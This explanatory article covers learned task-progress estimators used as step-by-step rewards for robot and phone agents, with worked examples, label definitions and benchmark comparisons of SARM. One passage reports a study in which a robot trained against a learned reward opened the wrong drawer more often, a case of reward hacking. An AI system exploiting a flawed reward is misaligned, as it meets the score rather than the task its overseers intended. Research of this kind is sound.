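# Learned estimators of task progress as step-by-step rewards for robots and screen-using agents

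## Why agents are rewarded for progress

A progress estimator is a learned model that estimates how far a task has advanced, given the goal and a record of what an agent has done so far. Its output is usually a number between 0 at the start and 1 at completion. Engineers use these scores to train robots and, more recently, GUI agents, which operate a phone or computer through its graphical interface. Most of the work comes from robotics. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, from early methods that infer progress from the order of frames in a successful video to recent ones that use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text.

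The need for a progress score comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The easiest reward to define is one given at the end of an attempt, based only on whether it succeeded. When a task takes minutes and dozens of actions, that reward gives the agent very little information about what to do differently next time.

### Two tasks and some vocabulary

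In the robot task, a two-armed robot takes a crumpled T-shirt out of a box, flattens it on a table, folds it and places it neatly in a corner. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the robot five minutes for the whole sequence. In the phone task, an agent opens WikiHow, an app of how-to articles, finds a particular article and bookmarks it. *Mobile-Env* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes 150 test tasks that use a fixed copy of 107,448 WikiHow pages, so that every agent sees the same content. Fifty-one of the tasks require an action inside an article, such as bookmarking it or voting for it.

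An agent's *policy* is the model that chooses its actions. *PROGRM* (2025), which trains phone agents on the WikiHow tasks, lets the policy choose from seven kinds of action, including tapping, typing, scrolling and going back. A *demonstration* is a recorded execution of the task, usually successful and usually by a person. Chen and colleagues collected 200 hours of people folding shirts by remote control, and fully folding a crumpled shirt typically took one to three minutes. A *rollout* is one attempt by the policy. In the *PROGRM* training data, successful attempts at phone tasks average 14 steps and failed ones average 27.

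An agent receives an *outcome reward* only at the end of an attempt, such as 1 if the shirt is folded in the corner within five minutes and 0 otherwise. It receives a *dense reward* at every step or nearly every step, such as 0.02 for a pull that flattens the cloth a little and −0.02 for one that bunches it up.

A *value function* gives the total reward a policy can expect from a given state onward, according to OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching text on reinforcement learning. If the only reward is a 1 for success, the value of a state is the policy's chance of succeeding from there. For example, if a policy gets each of the four folding stages right 38% of the time and can't retry a stage, its chance of finishing from the crumpled shirt is 0.38⁴, or about 2%. That chance rises with each stage it completes.

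| State of the shirt | Attempts out of 100 that get this far | Value from here |
|---|---|---|
| Crumpled, in the box | 100 | 0.02 |
| On the table | 38 | 0.05 |
| Flattened | 14 | 0.14 |
| Folded | 5 | 0.38 |
| Placed in the corner | 2 | 1 (done) |

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. In symbols, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s,a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a there and follows its policy afterward. When the shirt is flat, V is 0.14, so a grip that raises the chance of success to 0.20 has an advantage of 0.06, and a tug that wrinkles the cloth and lowers the chance to 0.05 has an advantage of −0.09.

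### One number for fifty steps

Suppose an agent makes 100 rollouts of 50 steps each, and 2% of them succeed. There are then only 100 rewards, two 1s and ninety-eight 0s, for evaluating 5,000 actions. A phone agent that typed nonsense into the search box gets a 0, and so does one that found the right article but stopped one tap before bookmarking it. The 98 failures therefore give no information about which of their steps were good. The two successes aren't much more informative, since each 1 applies to all 50 steps, including any mistakes.

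The problem gets worse when the training rule uses these rewards to update the agent. A common rule subtracts the average reward, here 0.02, and makes every action in a rollout more or less likely in proportion to the result. Each step of a successful rollout is then weighted by +0.98, and each step of a failed one by −0.02. The rule therefore makes the actions at 4,900 steps less likely, though many of them were sensible.

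Suppose 30 of the 100 phone rollouts opened the right article and 28 of those failed. Training pushes "open this article" down 28 times, for a total of −0.56, and up twice, for a total of +1.96. The sum is positive, so over enough rollouts training does reinforce the useful step. But the positive part comes entirely from two lucky attempts. A batch of 32 rollouts from this policy contains no success about half the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52), and then every reward equals the average and the batch doesn't change the policy. It is easy to run more attempts on a phone emulator, but 100 shirt-folding attempts on a robot take more than eight hours if each runs to the five-minute limit.

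The hypothetical policy in the table completes 59 stages across 100 attempts, but 51 of those stages go unrewarded because they belong to attempts that ended with a reward of 0.

*PROGRM* includes an agent's failed attempt at a phone task in which the fourth and fifth actions brought it measurably closer to its goal. A network trained to predict only success or failure marked the attempt as a failure, which penalizes those two actions along with the rest. Failed attempts supply 127,384 of the 207,102 steps in the project's training data for reward models, some of which is synthetic. Zhang and colleagues, who built Mobile-Env, also identify sparse rewards as a common difficulty in reinforcement learning, which complex screens and a large choice of actions make worse.

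How much this hurts depends on the starting policy. A success rate near 2% is realistic for folding a crumpled shirt, since a policy that only copied Chen and colleagues' 200 hours of demonstrations folded none in 12 trials. That rate is too low for the phone tasks, where the language model that *PROGRM* started from completed 31% before any training. For those tasks, the unfair penalty on useful steps matters more than the lack of successes.

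Outcome rewards can also work on robots. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy on laundry, box assembly and espresso making with a success-or-failure label for each attempt, plus occasional human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, their method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. However, they started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They also trained a value function to predict how many steps remained until success, then used it to estimate each action's advantage rather than applying the final label equally to every action. Over a video of folding, the function's output rises as the work advances and drops at mistakes. The value function is therefore close to a progress estimator, even though the method used only outcome rewards.

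### Rewards written by hand

The older solution is for an engineer to write the dense reward as a formula. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* contains a typical example, for a task in which a simulated robot must put a red cube on a green one within 50 steps.

Suppose a robot is learning to stack a red cube on a green one. Until it grasps the red cube, its reward at each step is 2 × (1 − tanh(5d)), where d is the distance in meters from the gripper to the cube and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. The reward is 0.48 per step at 20 cm and 1.51 at 5 cm. Once the robot holds the cube, the reward rises to 4 plus a bonus of up to 1 that grows as the cube nears its spot above the green one. With the cube in place, the robot gets 6 plus up to 1 for opening the gripper and leaving the cube still. The reward for full success is 8. At every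 stage, the robot can increase its reward by making a small improvement, so it can learn to make progress.

The formula needs the exact positions of both cubes and the gripper, the opening of the fingers, the speed and spin of the red cube, and whether the robot is grasping it. The test for success tolerates a height error of 5 mm. A simulator has these values in memory because it computes the scene from them. A real robot can calculate its gripper's position from its joints, but for the cubes it has only camera images, which record pixel colors rather than positions, and the gripper may well be hiding a cube. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) propose predicting rewards from images because good dense rewards usually depend on privileged information that only a simulator has.

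A shirt is harder still. Three coordinates and an orientation describe a cube completely, but no list that short describes crumpled cloth, and half of the cloth is hidden under the other half. Even with perfect sensors, someone would have to decide which measurements count as "nearly flat."

Phones are a partial exception, since a program can read the software's state. Mobile-Env reads the text on the screen, the tree of interface elements, the system logs and the agent's replies to the user. It uses these signals to give an intermediate reward each time the agent completes one part of its instructions. But people had to specify those checks. The 150 WikiHow tasks come from 13 hand-made templates, and a different app would need its own.

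### What a progress estimator takes in and puts out

A progress estimator replaces the formula with a model trained on examples. The model usually receives the goal as a sentence, such as "fold the T-shirt," and sometimes as a picture of the finished state. The observations may be a single image, a short window of recent frames, or everything since the start. Chen and colleagues use a sequence of video frames and the robot's joint positions. The *PROGRM* estimator takes the agent's past actions and the current screen.

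History matters because one image can fit several degrees of progress. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a robot that must pick up and place several objects, where the first and second picks look almost identical but belong to different points in the task. This ambiguity also makes estimating progress harder than detecting success, since a success detector only has to recognize the end, while a progress estimator has to place the current moment within the task, even in attempts that will never reach the end.

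An estimator typically outputs one number, the *progress score*. Some models instead predict the change in progress between two moments, or only which of two states is further along.

The most direct use of the score is as a reward. If the shirt's score rises from 0.40 to 0.46 over a few movements, the robot earns the *progress difference*, 0.06, for those movements. If it then drags a sleeve back under the shirt and the score falls to 0.38, it loses 0.08. Methods differ in the exact formula. With this reward, the phone agent that found the article but didn't bookmark it would keep the credit for finding the article.

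The score can also determine which demonstrations a policy copies, and how closely. People who fold shirts by remote control fumble, pause and redo things, and plain imitation gives all of this equal weight. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to moments when their estimator registered progress. After the same number of training steps on the same 200 hours of recordings, their policy folded 8 of 12 crumpled shirts, compared with 0 of 12 for plain imitation. Keeping only demonstrations shorter than two minutes, a much simpler filter, also gave 0 of 12. Twelve trials is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

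Finally, a progress score can serve as a monitor while the agent works. If the score stalls or falls, the system can stop, retry or call a person. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a garment-folding system in which the network that chooses the actions also predicts success and progress. The system uses these predictions to estimate advantages during training, and to help detect failures and choose among candidate actions during execution. It came first of 62 teams in the simulation round of a folding competition and second in the real-world final. Larchenko ran few formal tests with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much the progress predictions contributed to these results.

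Whether any of these uses can be trusted depends on what the score measures, whether it is accurate on the agent's own behavior, and what happens when a policy is trained to raise it.

Papers disagree on what the score means. *PROGRM* defines progress as the percentage of the task completed, while the value function of Amin and colleagues predicts the number of steps remaining. A shirt that is nearly folded but badly tangled could score well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

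Estimators can misjudge an agent's own behavior because they learn largely from successful demonstrations, in which nearly every step moves the task forward. A policy in training drops things, stalls and undoes its own work. *Event2Reward* (2026) warns that a model trained to treat elapsed time as progress may mistake such setbacks for progress and reward them. Chen and colleagues normally add *rewinding* to the training data, playing part of a successful video backward to imitate lost progress. Without it, their estimator did just as well on human demonstrations. But it correctly sorted only 30 of the robot's own 36 rollouts into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 35 with rewinding, and it tended to err by rating rollouts too highly.

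Training a policy against a score can bring out errors that were hardly noticeable before. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, with a reward from Robometer, a model that evaluates robot videos. When the reward was Robometer's estimate of success, the robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from Robometer's step-by-step progress predictions, together with a rule that ended the attempt once success looked likely, the increases were 5.7 and 11.1 points. Rewarding the robot based on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

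## What "task progress" can mean

Suppose a robot has to put two mugs on a shelf. It shelves the first at frame 40. It lifts the second almost to the shelf, drops it back onto the table at frame 70, picks it up again and shelves it at frame 130, which ends the episode. At frame 80, the second mug is lying on the table, unbroken, about where it started. Depending on the definition, the robot's progress at frame 80 is 0.62, 0.5 or not a number.

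### Five definitions and one dropped mug

*Elapsed fraction* is t/T, where t is the current frame and T is the length of a successful episode. At frame 80 it is 80/130, or 0.62. It was 0.53 just before the mug dropped, so the label rose despite the drop. It also can't be calculated at frame 80, because T is known only when the episode ends.

*Steps remaining* is T − t, which is 50 here. In a single recording this count falls by one at every frame, so the drop doesn't affect it. The count is more informative when a model averages it over many recordings. Suppose that in nine out of ten recordings that reach a moment like frame 69, the mug is on the shelf five frames later, and in the tenth it falls and takes 61 more frames to get there. The average is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 61, or about 11. If the task takes 50 more frames on average from moments like frame 80, the expected number of steps remaining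 jumps from about 11 to 50 when the mug falls.

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot model to predict this expected number of steps and shows that it is a value function with the sign reversed. If the reward is −1 at every step until the robot reaches the goal, the expected total future reward is minus the expected number of steps left. The expected number depends on who produced the training data. If people recorded it by remote control, the model predicts how long a person controlling the robot would need, which may be much less than the robot needs on its own.

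*Share of stages completed* is the number of finished stages divided by the total. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, with steady progress within each stage. They think it reflects the structure of long tasks better than time does. With one stage per mug, the robot has finished 0.5 of the task at frame 80. But someone has to list the stages and decide how finely to divide the task. With four stages (grasp, place, grasp, place), the share is 0.75 just before the drop. Afterward it is 0.75 or 0.5, depending on whether a lost grasp still counts. On a phone, the stages would be key steps such as opening the right article.

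A demonstration can supply the list. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give a model a demonstration and one image from another moment of the task, and ask how far along the task is in that image. If the image doesn't fit the demonstration, the correct answer is "N/A."

*Chance of success* is a policy's probability of finishing the task from the current state, like the values in the shirt-folding table. The recording isn't enough to determine it, because it shows only one continuation, which happened to succeed. Someone also has to choose a time limit and the policy that takes over at frame 80. A policy that gets a mug from the table to the shelf 60% of the time has a 0.36 chance of success at the start, 0.6 at frame 40, perhaps 0.9 when the second mug is nearly on the shelf, and 0.6 again at frame 80. A skilled person using the remote control might have a 0.99 chance at all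 four moments, so the drop would barely change it. With a limit of 100 frames, a policy that needs 50 frames to recover would have no chance at frame 80.

The choice of policy matters a lot. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied language models that solve math problems. They define a step's progress as the change it makes in the probability that a chosen policy, the "prover," will finish the solution with a correct answer. Every step scores about 0 if the prover is so strong that it succeeds even after bad steps, or so weak that it fails even after good ones. Useful provers are in between, and some are weaker than the model being trained.

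*Order only* means ranking two states without giving either a number. Frame 80 is behind frame 69 and ahead of frame 0. *Event2Reward* uses a similar example, in which a cup slips from the gripper on its way to a shelf. Progress after the slip is hard to put a number on, but it is clearly lower than just before. For the same reason, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robot executions, labels progress in stretches of video only as rising or falling.

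Even ranking moments by progress requires rules for what counts as a setback or a recovery. In *Event2Reward*, a failed grasp counts as a step backward only if the robot already had hold of the object, and renewed movement counts as recovery only once the robot has restored what it lost. A ranking also omits the size of each change. A mug that slips a centimeter in the gripper and a mug that falls to the table both rank behind the moment before, and the ranking doesn't show which loss is worse.

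| Meaning of progress | Frame 69 (mug almost on the shelf) | Frame 80 (mug back on the table) | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed fraction | 0.53 | 0.62 | The final length of the episode |
| Steps remaining in this recording | 61 | 50 | The final length of the episode |
| Share of stages, one per mug | 0.5 | 0.5 | A list of stages, and a rule for undone work |
| Chance of success | No number | No number | A policy to continue, and a time limit |
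| Order only | Ahead of frame 80 | Behind frame 69, ahead of frame 0 | A rule for what counts as ahead |

### Which length to divide by

Engineers usually rescale the number of remaining steps so that short and long tasks are comparable. The choice of denominator changes what the label means. Dividing by the length of the episode itself gives

−(T − t)/T = t/T − 1.

This label is the elapsed fraction minus one. At frame 80 it is −50/130, or −0.38, which is 0.62 − 1. Subtracting a constant adds no information, so a model trained on this label learns the same thing as one trained on elapsed fraction.

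Dividing by a length fixed for the task gives a different quantity. If the longest episode allowed for shelving two mugs is 200 frames, frame 80 of the original episode scores −50/200, or −0.25. In a second episode, the robot drops nothing and shelves the first mug at frame 40 and the second at frame 90. At frame 40, one mug is on the shelf, the other is on the table and 50 frames remain, just as at frame 80 of the original episode. Both moments score −0.25 with the fixed denominator, but dividing by each episode's own length gives −0.56 in the second episode and −0.38 in the original, although the robot is in the same situation.

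The two formulas are easy to confuse. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train the reward model in *SARM2* on −(T − t)/T. They describe this as following Amin and colleagues, who divide by the maximum episode length for each task instead of T.

A fixed denominator makes episodes comparable, but the label still doesn't respond to mistakes. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *UR-VC* that over any H frames of a T-frame episode, elapsed fraction rises by H/T, whatever the robot does. From frame 70 to frame 80, it rises by 10/130, or 0.08, even though the mug is on the table. With the fixed denominator, the label rises by 10/200, or 0.05, every ten frames in every successful episode. Either label can decrease when the mug falls only if it is averaged over similar moments in different recordings.

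### Does time measure progress?

The survey by Zhang and colleagues identifies time as the most common source of automatic progress labels. The rationale is that later frames of a successful episode are closer to the goal, so time measures progress. This reasoning depends on five assumptions.

1. The episode succeeds. A failed rollout has no moment T at which it reaches the goal, and dividing by the length of the recording would give its last frame a score of 1.

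2. The task never moves backward. Zhao and colleagues show a robot smoothing a garment until a grasp slips and the wrinkles return, while t/T keeps rising. They then estimated the progress of each frame from similar-looking frames in other episodes. Over 150 episodes of cloth folding, 13.4% of frames came just before a decline of more than 0.02 within about 1.7 seconds. Nobody measured the true progress in these videos, so this is only an estimate, but it suggests that setbacks are common even in demonstrations.

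3. Equal amounts of time bring equal amounts of progress. The survey notes that waiting, searching and careful alignment can produce long plateaus, and that completing a subgoal can produce a sudden jump. A robot that spends 20 frames hovering over a mug gets as much credit for them as for 20 frames of carrying it.

4. The same fraction means the same thing in every episode. In the two mug episodes, one mug on the shelf and one on the table is worth 0.44 in the quick episode and 0.62 in the slow one. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model trained on such labels may account for the difference with irrelevant features, such as the texture of the cloth or the speed of the operator.

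5. A model trained on these labels responds to the state of the task and not simply to the passage of time. Successful videos can't show which it does, because progress and time rise together. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for models that score robot behavior, separates them by reversing the order of the recorded states while the playback time runs forward. A model that relies on the clock keeps raising its score as the robot's work comes undone.

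Despite these objections, later frames of successful episodes are, on average, closer to the goal than earlier ones. The corrected estimates from Zhao and colleagues still have a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed fraction, although some of that agreement is built in because their method can't move any label by more than 0.3. Still, elapsed time is probably good enough for telling an early frame from a late one. It is much worse as a step-by-step reward, which depends on differences between nearby frames, where setbacks and plateaus matter most.

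### Detours and broken mugs

Sometimes a robot has to move away from the goal to reach it. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a robot carries each of several red blocks to a green mat and back to its original place, so the finished scene looks like the starting scene. A score based on resemblance to the finished scene would start at its highest and fall when the robot picked up the first block. Measuring progress as the share of stages completed handles this case well, as long as the list of stages includes the outward trips.

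Progress is harder to define when a detour is unplanned. Ghasemipour and colleagues show a robot that has to insert a peg into a socket. When it drops the peg, the predicted number of remaining steps rises. The robot then picks the peg up at an angle that makes insertion impossible, and the prediction stays high. When it drops the peg again, the prediction falls, because the robot can now grasp the peg properly.

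Dropping the peg was a setback the first time and an improvement the second time. If "peg grasped" is a stage, the share of stages completed falls at both drops, which is wrong for the second. A ranking rule that always puts a lost grasp behind a secure one is wrong there too. Expected steps remaining correctly rises at the first drop and falls at the second, because it depends on what usually happens next. Chance of success would also rise at the second drop if the policy taking over would otherwise keep pushing at the wrong angle.

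Now suppose that the second mug falls to the floor and shatters at frame 125 instead of landing safely on the table. Elapsed fraction and the number of steps remaining are both undefined, because the episode will never succeed. For steps remaining, Amin and colleagues assign failed episodes a large negative value. Share of stages is still 0.5, since the first mug is on the shelf. Chance of success is 0 under any policy.

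These last two definitions even rank the start of the episode and the broken mug in opposite orders. The share of stages is 0 at the start and 0.5 after the mug breaks, while the chance of success falls from 0.36 to 0. *Event2Reward* is closer to the first definition, since its labeling rules allow a failed attempt to keep partial progress. Both definitions are reasonable, but someone who wants to know how much of the work is done needs the share of stages, while a system deciding whether to abandon the attempt needs the chance of success.

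Data on recoverable mistakes can't show which view an estimator should take. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,156 robot episodes and marked the frames that contain errors, such as empty grasps and dropped objects. Their progress labels fall during an error and rise again afterward. But every episode ends in success, so the collection contains no mistake that the robot couldn't undo.

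### Why one image is not enough

In the mug task, a picture of the shelf and table usually shows how far the robot has got. When a task repeats an action, as with the look-alike picks mentioned earlier, a picture may not be enough. *ActMem* (2026), which describes a robot policy with a memory, measures how similar two such moments can be when a robot pours wine into a mug twice. Over 100 demonstrations, the average visual features at the end of the first pour and at the end of the second had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The robot is halfway through the task after the first pour and has finished pouring after the second. All five definitions put the second moment ahead of the first, but a model that sees only the current image has almost no information to distinguish them. In the policy's internal memory, the similarity between the two moments was only 0.22.

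In reinforcement learning theory, a "state" contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Amin and colleagues assume that their robot's observations meet this standard, but note in a footnote that this isn't true in general. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a cup. The cup's position is visible now, but the robot washed it earlier.

The block task in *ProgressCompass* shows three ways the past can matter. While the robot is carrying a block back, the image doesn't show which place the block came from. While it is moving the middle block, the image doesn't show whether the left one has already made its round trip. And the images just before and just after the robot puts a block down are almost identical, though the step is finished only in the second.

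Zhang and colleagues prove that no amount of training can overcome this for a model that sees only the current image. Suppose two identical images have true progress p₁ and p₂, which differ by δ. The model has to give both the same score v, and |v − p₁| + |v − p₂| is at least δ, so the average error is at least δ/2. For the two pours, with true values of 0.5 and 1, the average error is at least 0.25.

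The same argument applies to longer repetitions. If a robot presses a button eight times and every press looks the same, the true values after each press are 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. The best single estimate for all eight is 0.5, which is off by 0.25 on average. When Zhang and colleagues tested an existing estimator on such a task, it gave nearly the same score for all eight presses.

Wang and colleagues explain that a model trained to minimize squared error tends to average the possible values, so its output can match none of them. For the two pours, it would output 0.75, which is correct for neither.

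Giving the model the whole video may not solve the problem, because models usually process only a sample of the frames. Suppose a button press lasts 10 frames in a 1,000-frame video, and the model receives 8 frames chosen at random. The chance that none of them shows the press is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Even if one does, the model still has to work out that the press matters and count it.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much difference this makes by running five existing estimators on 120 episodes from 24 tasks in which progress depends on the past. The average errors ranged from 16 to 31 points on a 100-point scale, even though some of the estimators could use the whole preceding video. When the researchers replaced the overall instruction with a description of the current subtask, including the missing facts about the past, the errors fell by 77% to 82%, to between 3 and 7 points.

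Only part of that improvement came from the descriptions, because the researchers also supplied each subtask's true starting position within the whole task. When each model instead had to continue from its own previous estimate, its error fell by 7% to 70%. At least for some models, much of the difficulty was keeping track of how much was already done.

Automated systems can supply part of this missing information. In *ProgressCompass*, general-purpose VLMs identify the current step and check whether it is finished, while an unchanged progress estimator scores only that step. This cut the estimator's average error from 25 points to 9. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues instead use one model that keeps a written list of completed and pending steps and updates it after every few seconds of video.

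## Labels from clock time and from stages

To train a progress estimator, engineers need recordings in which every frame has a progress value. Most estimators learn from these values by regression. Each training example has a few video frames, a description of the task and a target y between 0 and 1. The network outputs an estimate ŷ, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, (ŷ − y)². For a target of 0.70 and an estimate of 0.50, the squared error is 0.04.

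Some estimators predict a probability for each of several progress bins instead of a single number. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) spreads each target over neighboring bins. With a bin at every tenth, for example, a target of 0.53 could become 70% at 0.5 and 30% at 0.6. Training raises the probabilities of the correct bins, and the progress score is the weighted average of all the bins. If the frames fit both 0.2 and 0.8, the network can put equal weight on both, but the score is still 0.5.

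Choosing a loss is easy compared with finding good targets, since nobody measures progress while recording a demonstration.

### The noise in time labels

The easiest target to compute is the elapsed fraction, y = t/T, which needs only the frame numbers of a successful recording. The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes a 2021 method that used demonstration time this way.

Suppose one person flattens a shirt in 15 seconds and folds it in 60, while another takes 120 seconds to flatten it and 30 to fold it. At the moment the shirt is flat, the time label is 0.2 in the first recording and 0.8 in the second. Chen and colleagues report the same range for fully flattened shirts.

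If the labels for flat shirts are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, a network trained on them tends to predict their average, 0.5, with an average squared error of about 0.03.

More data helps only if it comes from new recordings. Zhao and colleagues describe a time label as the true progress plus a timing error specific to the recording. Neighboring frames share most of that error, so averaging over them doesn't remove it.

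### Average stage lengths

SARM, the shirt-folding estimator, replaces time labels with stage labels. Chen and colleagues first listed the stages. Annotators then watched each video from the overhead camera and recorded the frames where each stage started and ended. They also marked serious mistakes, such as a robot arm hitting the table hard. The researchers discarded recordings with such mistakes or missing stages.

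The next step is to calculate each stage's average share of the episode. If stage k lasts Lᵢₖ frames in recording i, which has Tᵢ frames in total, then its average share over M recordings is

ᾱₖ = (1/M) Σᵢ Lᵢₖ/Tᵢ.

Adding up the shares of stages 1 to k gives Pₖ, the progress value at the end of stage k. Within a stage that runs from frame sₖ to frame eₖ, the label rises in a straight line:

yₜ = Pₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖ × (t − sₖ)/(eₖ − sₖ).

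For example, two recordings might show a person grabbing, flattening and folding a shirt. The stages last 20, 40 and 40 frames in the quick recording and 20, 140 and 40 frames in the slow one. As shares of each recording's length, that is 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 for the quick one and 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 for the slow one, so the average shares are 0.15, 0.55 and 0.30. With progress labels based on these averages, flattening runs from 0.15 to 0.70 and folding from 0.70 to 1 in both recordings.

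| Moment | Time label, quick recording | Time label, slow recording | Stage label, both recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt grabbed | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Halfway through flattening | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| Shirt flat | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Halfway through folding | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Shirt folded | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stage labels also change how much progress each frame adds. Folding took 40 frames in both recordings. With time labels, a frame of folding adds 0.010 in the quick recording but only 0.005 in the slow one, because the slow flattening made the whole recording longer. With stage labels, a frame of folding adds 0.0075 in both recordings, while a frame of flattening adds 0.014 in the quick one and 0.004 in the slow one. The slow operator therefore loses credit only for the stage that was slow.

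The stage label for a flat shirt, 0.70, is the average of the two time labels, 0.60 and 0.80. The same holds at every stage boundary, because adding up the stages' average shares gives the same result as averaging the boundary's time labels. With enough recordings, a network trained on raw time labels would therefore tend toward the same values at the boundaries. SARM's annotators mark the matching moments in advance, so the network doesn't have to average out the noise itself. The image-matching correction by Zhao and colleagues finds matching moments without annotators, and 98% of the frames in their folding recordings had a close match in another recording.

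Within a stage, SARM's labels still rise with elapsed time. If the slow operator needed 140 frames because the wrinkles came back twice, the label kept rising even as they came back.

In the real T-shirt recordings, the average shares were 5% for grabbing the shirt, 5% for moving it to the center, 25% for flattening, 55% for folding and 10% for placing it in the corner. A flat shirt therefore always has a label of 0.35. Chen and colleagues also annotated a separate set in more detail, dividing folding into five motions. Folding started at 0.35 in that set too, which suggests the averages are fairly stable, at least among recordings from one project.

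### Stage first, then position

SARM consists of two networks with the same basic design. The stage network gives each stage a probability, and the system picks the most likely one. The position network receives that stage along with the video and outputs a position within the stage from 0 to 1. The system converts the stage and position into a progress score with the formula that produced the labels. In the three-stage example, "flattening" and a position of 0.5 give 0.15 + 0.55 × 0.5, or 0.425.

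Both networks receive the first frame of the recording, eight frames taken one second apart, and the robot's joint positions. CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers, and a transformer combines the lists. Only the first frame has a marker for its place in the sequence, which makes it harder for the networks to use elapsed time as a shortcut. Training uses a classification loss for the stage and squared error for the position.

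A wrong stage can distort the score badly. If a shirt is half flattened but the stage network classifies the stage as folding and the position network outputs 0.5, the score is 0.85 instead of 0.425. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), who built a competing estimator, found that SARM's scores for towel folding jumped abruptly at stage boundaries.

Cao and colleagues train their model to limit the error from picking the wrong stage. The correct position is 0 if the model picks a stage that hasn't started and 1 if it picks one that is already finished. If SARM's position network followed this rule, the mistaken score for the half-flattened shirt would be 0.70, the lowest value for folding.

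### Sorting demonstrations and rollouts

Chen and colleagues compared SARM with six other estimators:

- GVL gives a VLM the frames in shuffled order and prompts it to estimate the progress of each.
- VLC trains a VLM to rank later frames above earlier ones.
- LIV scores images against the task description, after training on kitchen videos.
- VICtoR also compares images with text, to identify the current motion and how far it has got.
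- REDS learns a reward that rises in steps from stage annotations.
- ReWiND learns from time labels and rewound videos.

On 70 held-out demonstrations, SARM had a mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.019 for ReWiND, the next best estimator, or typical errors of about 9 and 14 points on a 100-point scale. But the errors were measured against stage labels, which SARM was trained to predict, so an estimator that had learned time labels perfectly would still have had errors on this test.

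The 36 rollouts by a real robot are a fairer test, because people could see how each one ended. Twelve succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed. A fixed rule sorts the rollouts into these three outcomes using each estimator's scores. A rollout counts as a success if its final score is above 0.8 and its scores over the last third average more than 0.6. Otherwise, it counts as a partial success if its average score is at least the median for the unsuccessful rollouts, and as a failure if not.

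The classification score is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 36. SARM got 35 right and one wrong, for a score of 34/36, or 0.94. Random guessing gets about 12 right, for a score of −0.33.

| Estimator | Squared error on demonstrations | Successes recognized (of 12) | Partial successes recognized (of 12) | Failures recognized (of 12) | Classification score |
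|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.009 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 0.94 |
| ReWiND | 0.019 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 0.50 |
| REDS | 0.036 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 0.50 |
| LIV | 0.021 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0.33 |
| VICtoR | 0.079 | 0 | 3 | 12 | −0.17 |
| VLC | 0.083 | 12 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| GVL | 0.064 | 0 | 6 | 5 | −0.39 |

The last column is calculated from the counts. Chen and colleagues report 0.16 for REDS and 0.00 for VICtoR, but these values don't match their own counts. With the corrected value for REDS, it ties with ReWiND instead of trailing LIV.

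VLC scored the rollouts too high, so it classified every success correctly but none of the other rollouts. GVL and VICtoR scored them too low and identified no successes. SARM's advantage over ReWiND and REDS came entirely from the unsuccessful rollouts. In one, the robot had almost finished folding the shirt when it crumpled it, then put it in the corner anyway. SARM's score reflected the failure, while ReWiND's was high at the end.

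SARM's lead may be smaller on other rollouts and tasks. The researchers scored many versions of SARM on apparently the same 36 rollouts and used the results to choose the final design. Some of those choices mattered as much as the stages did. With frames half a second apart instead of one second, SARM's classification score was only 0.50, the same as ReWiND's. On a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM sorted 30 of 36 rollouts correctly and ReWiND 28. Mao and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, found that SARM correctly judged 21 of 24 towel-folding episodes as successes or failures, and their own estimator all 24.

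### From shirt stages to action primitives

SARM needs a new list of stages, new annotations and new training for every task. SARM2 replaces the lists with 21 action primitives, which are short actions that occur in many tasks, such as grabbing, placing, inserting, sweeping and rolling. Chen and colleagues chose them from 200 hours of recordings of 100 tasks. The 21 primitives cover more than 90% of the recorded time, and a 22nd class covers everything else. The researchers trained the classifier on three hours of video for each class, 66 hours in total, to keep common actions from dominating.

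A primitive describes what the robot is doing but not how far along the task is. Folding and flattening count as the same primitive, even though a shirt ready for folding is much further along than a crumpled one. A robot that clears ten plates repeats the same grabbing and placing primitives ten times. SARM's method of adding up average shares doesn't work with such labels, so SARM2 uses the predicted primitive only as an extra input to a second network, which estimates progress.

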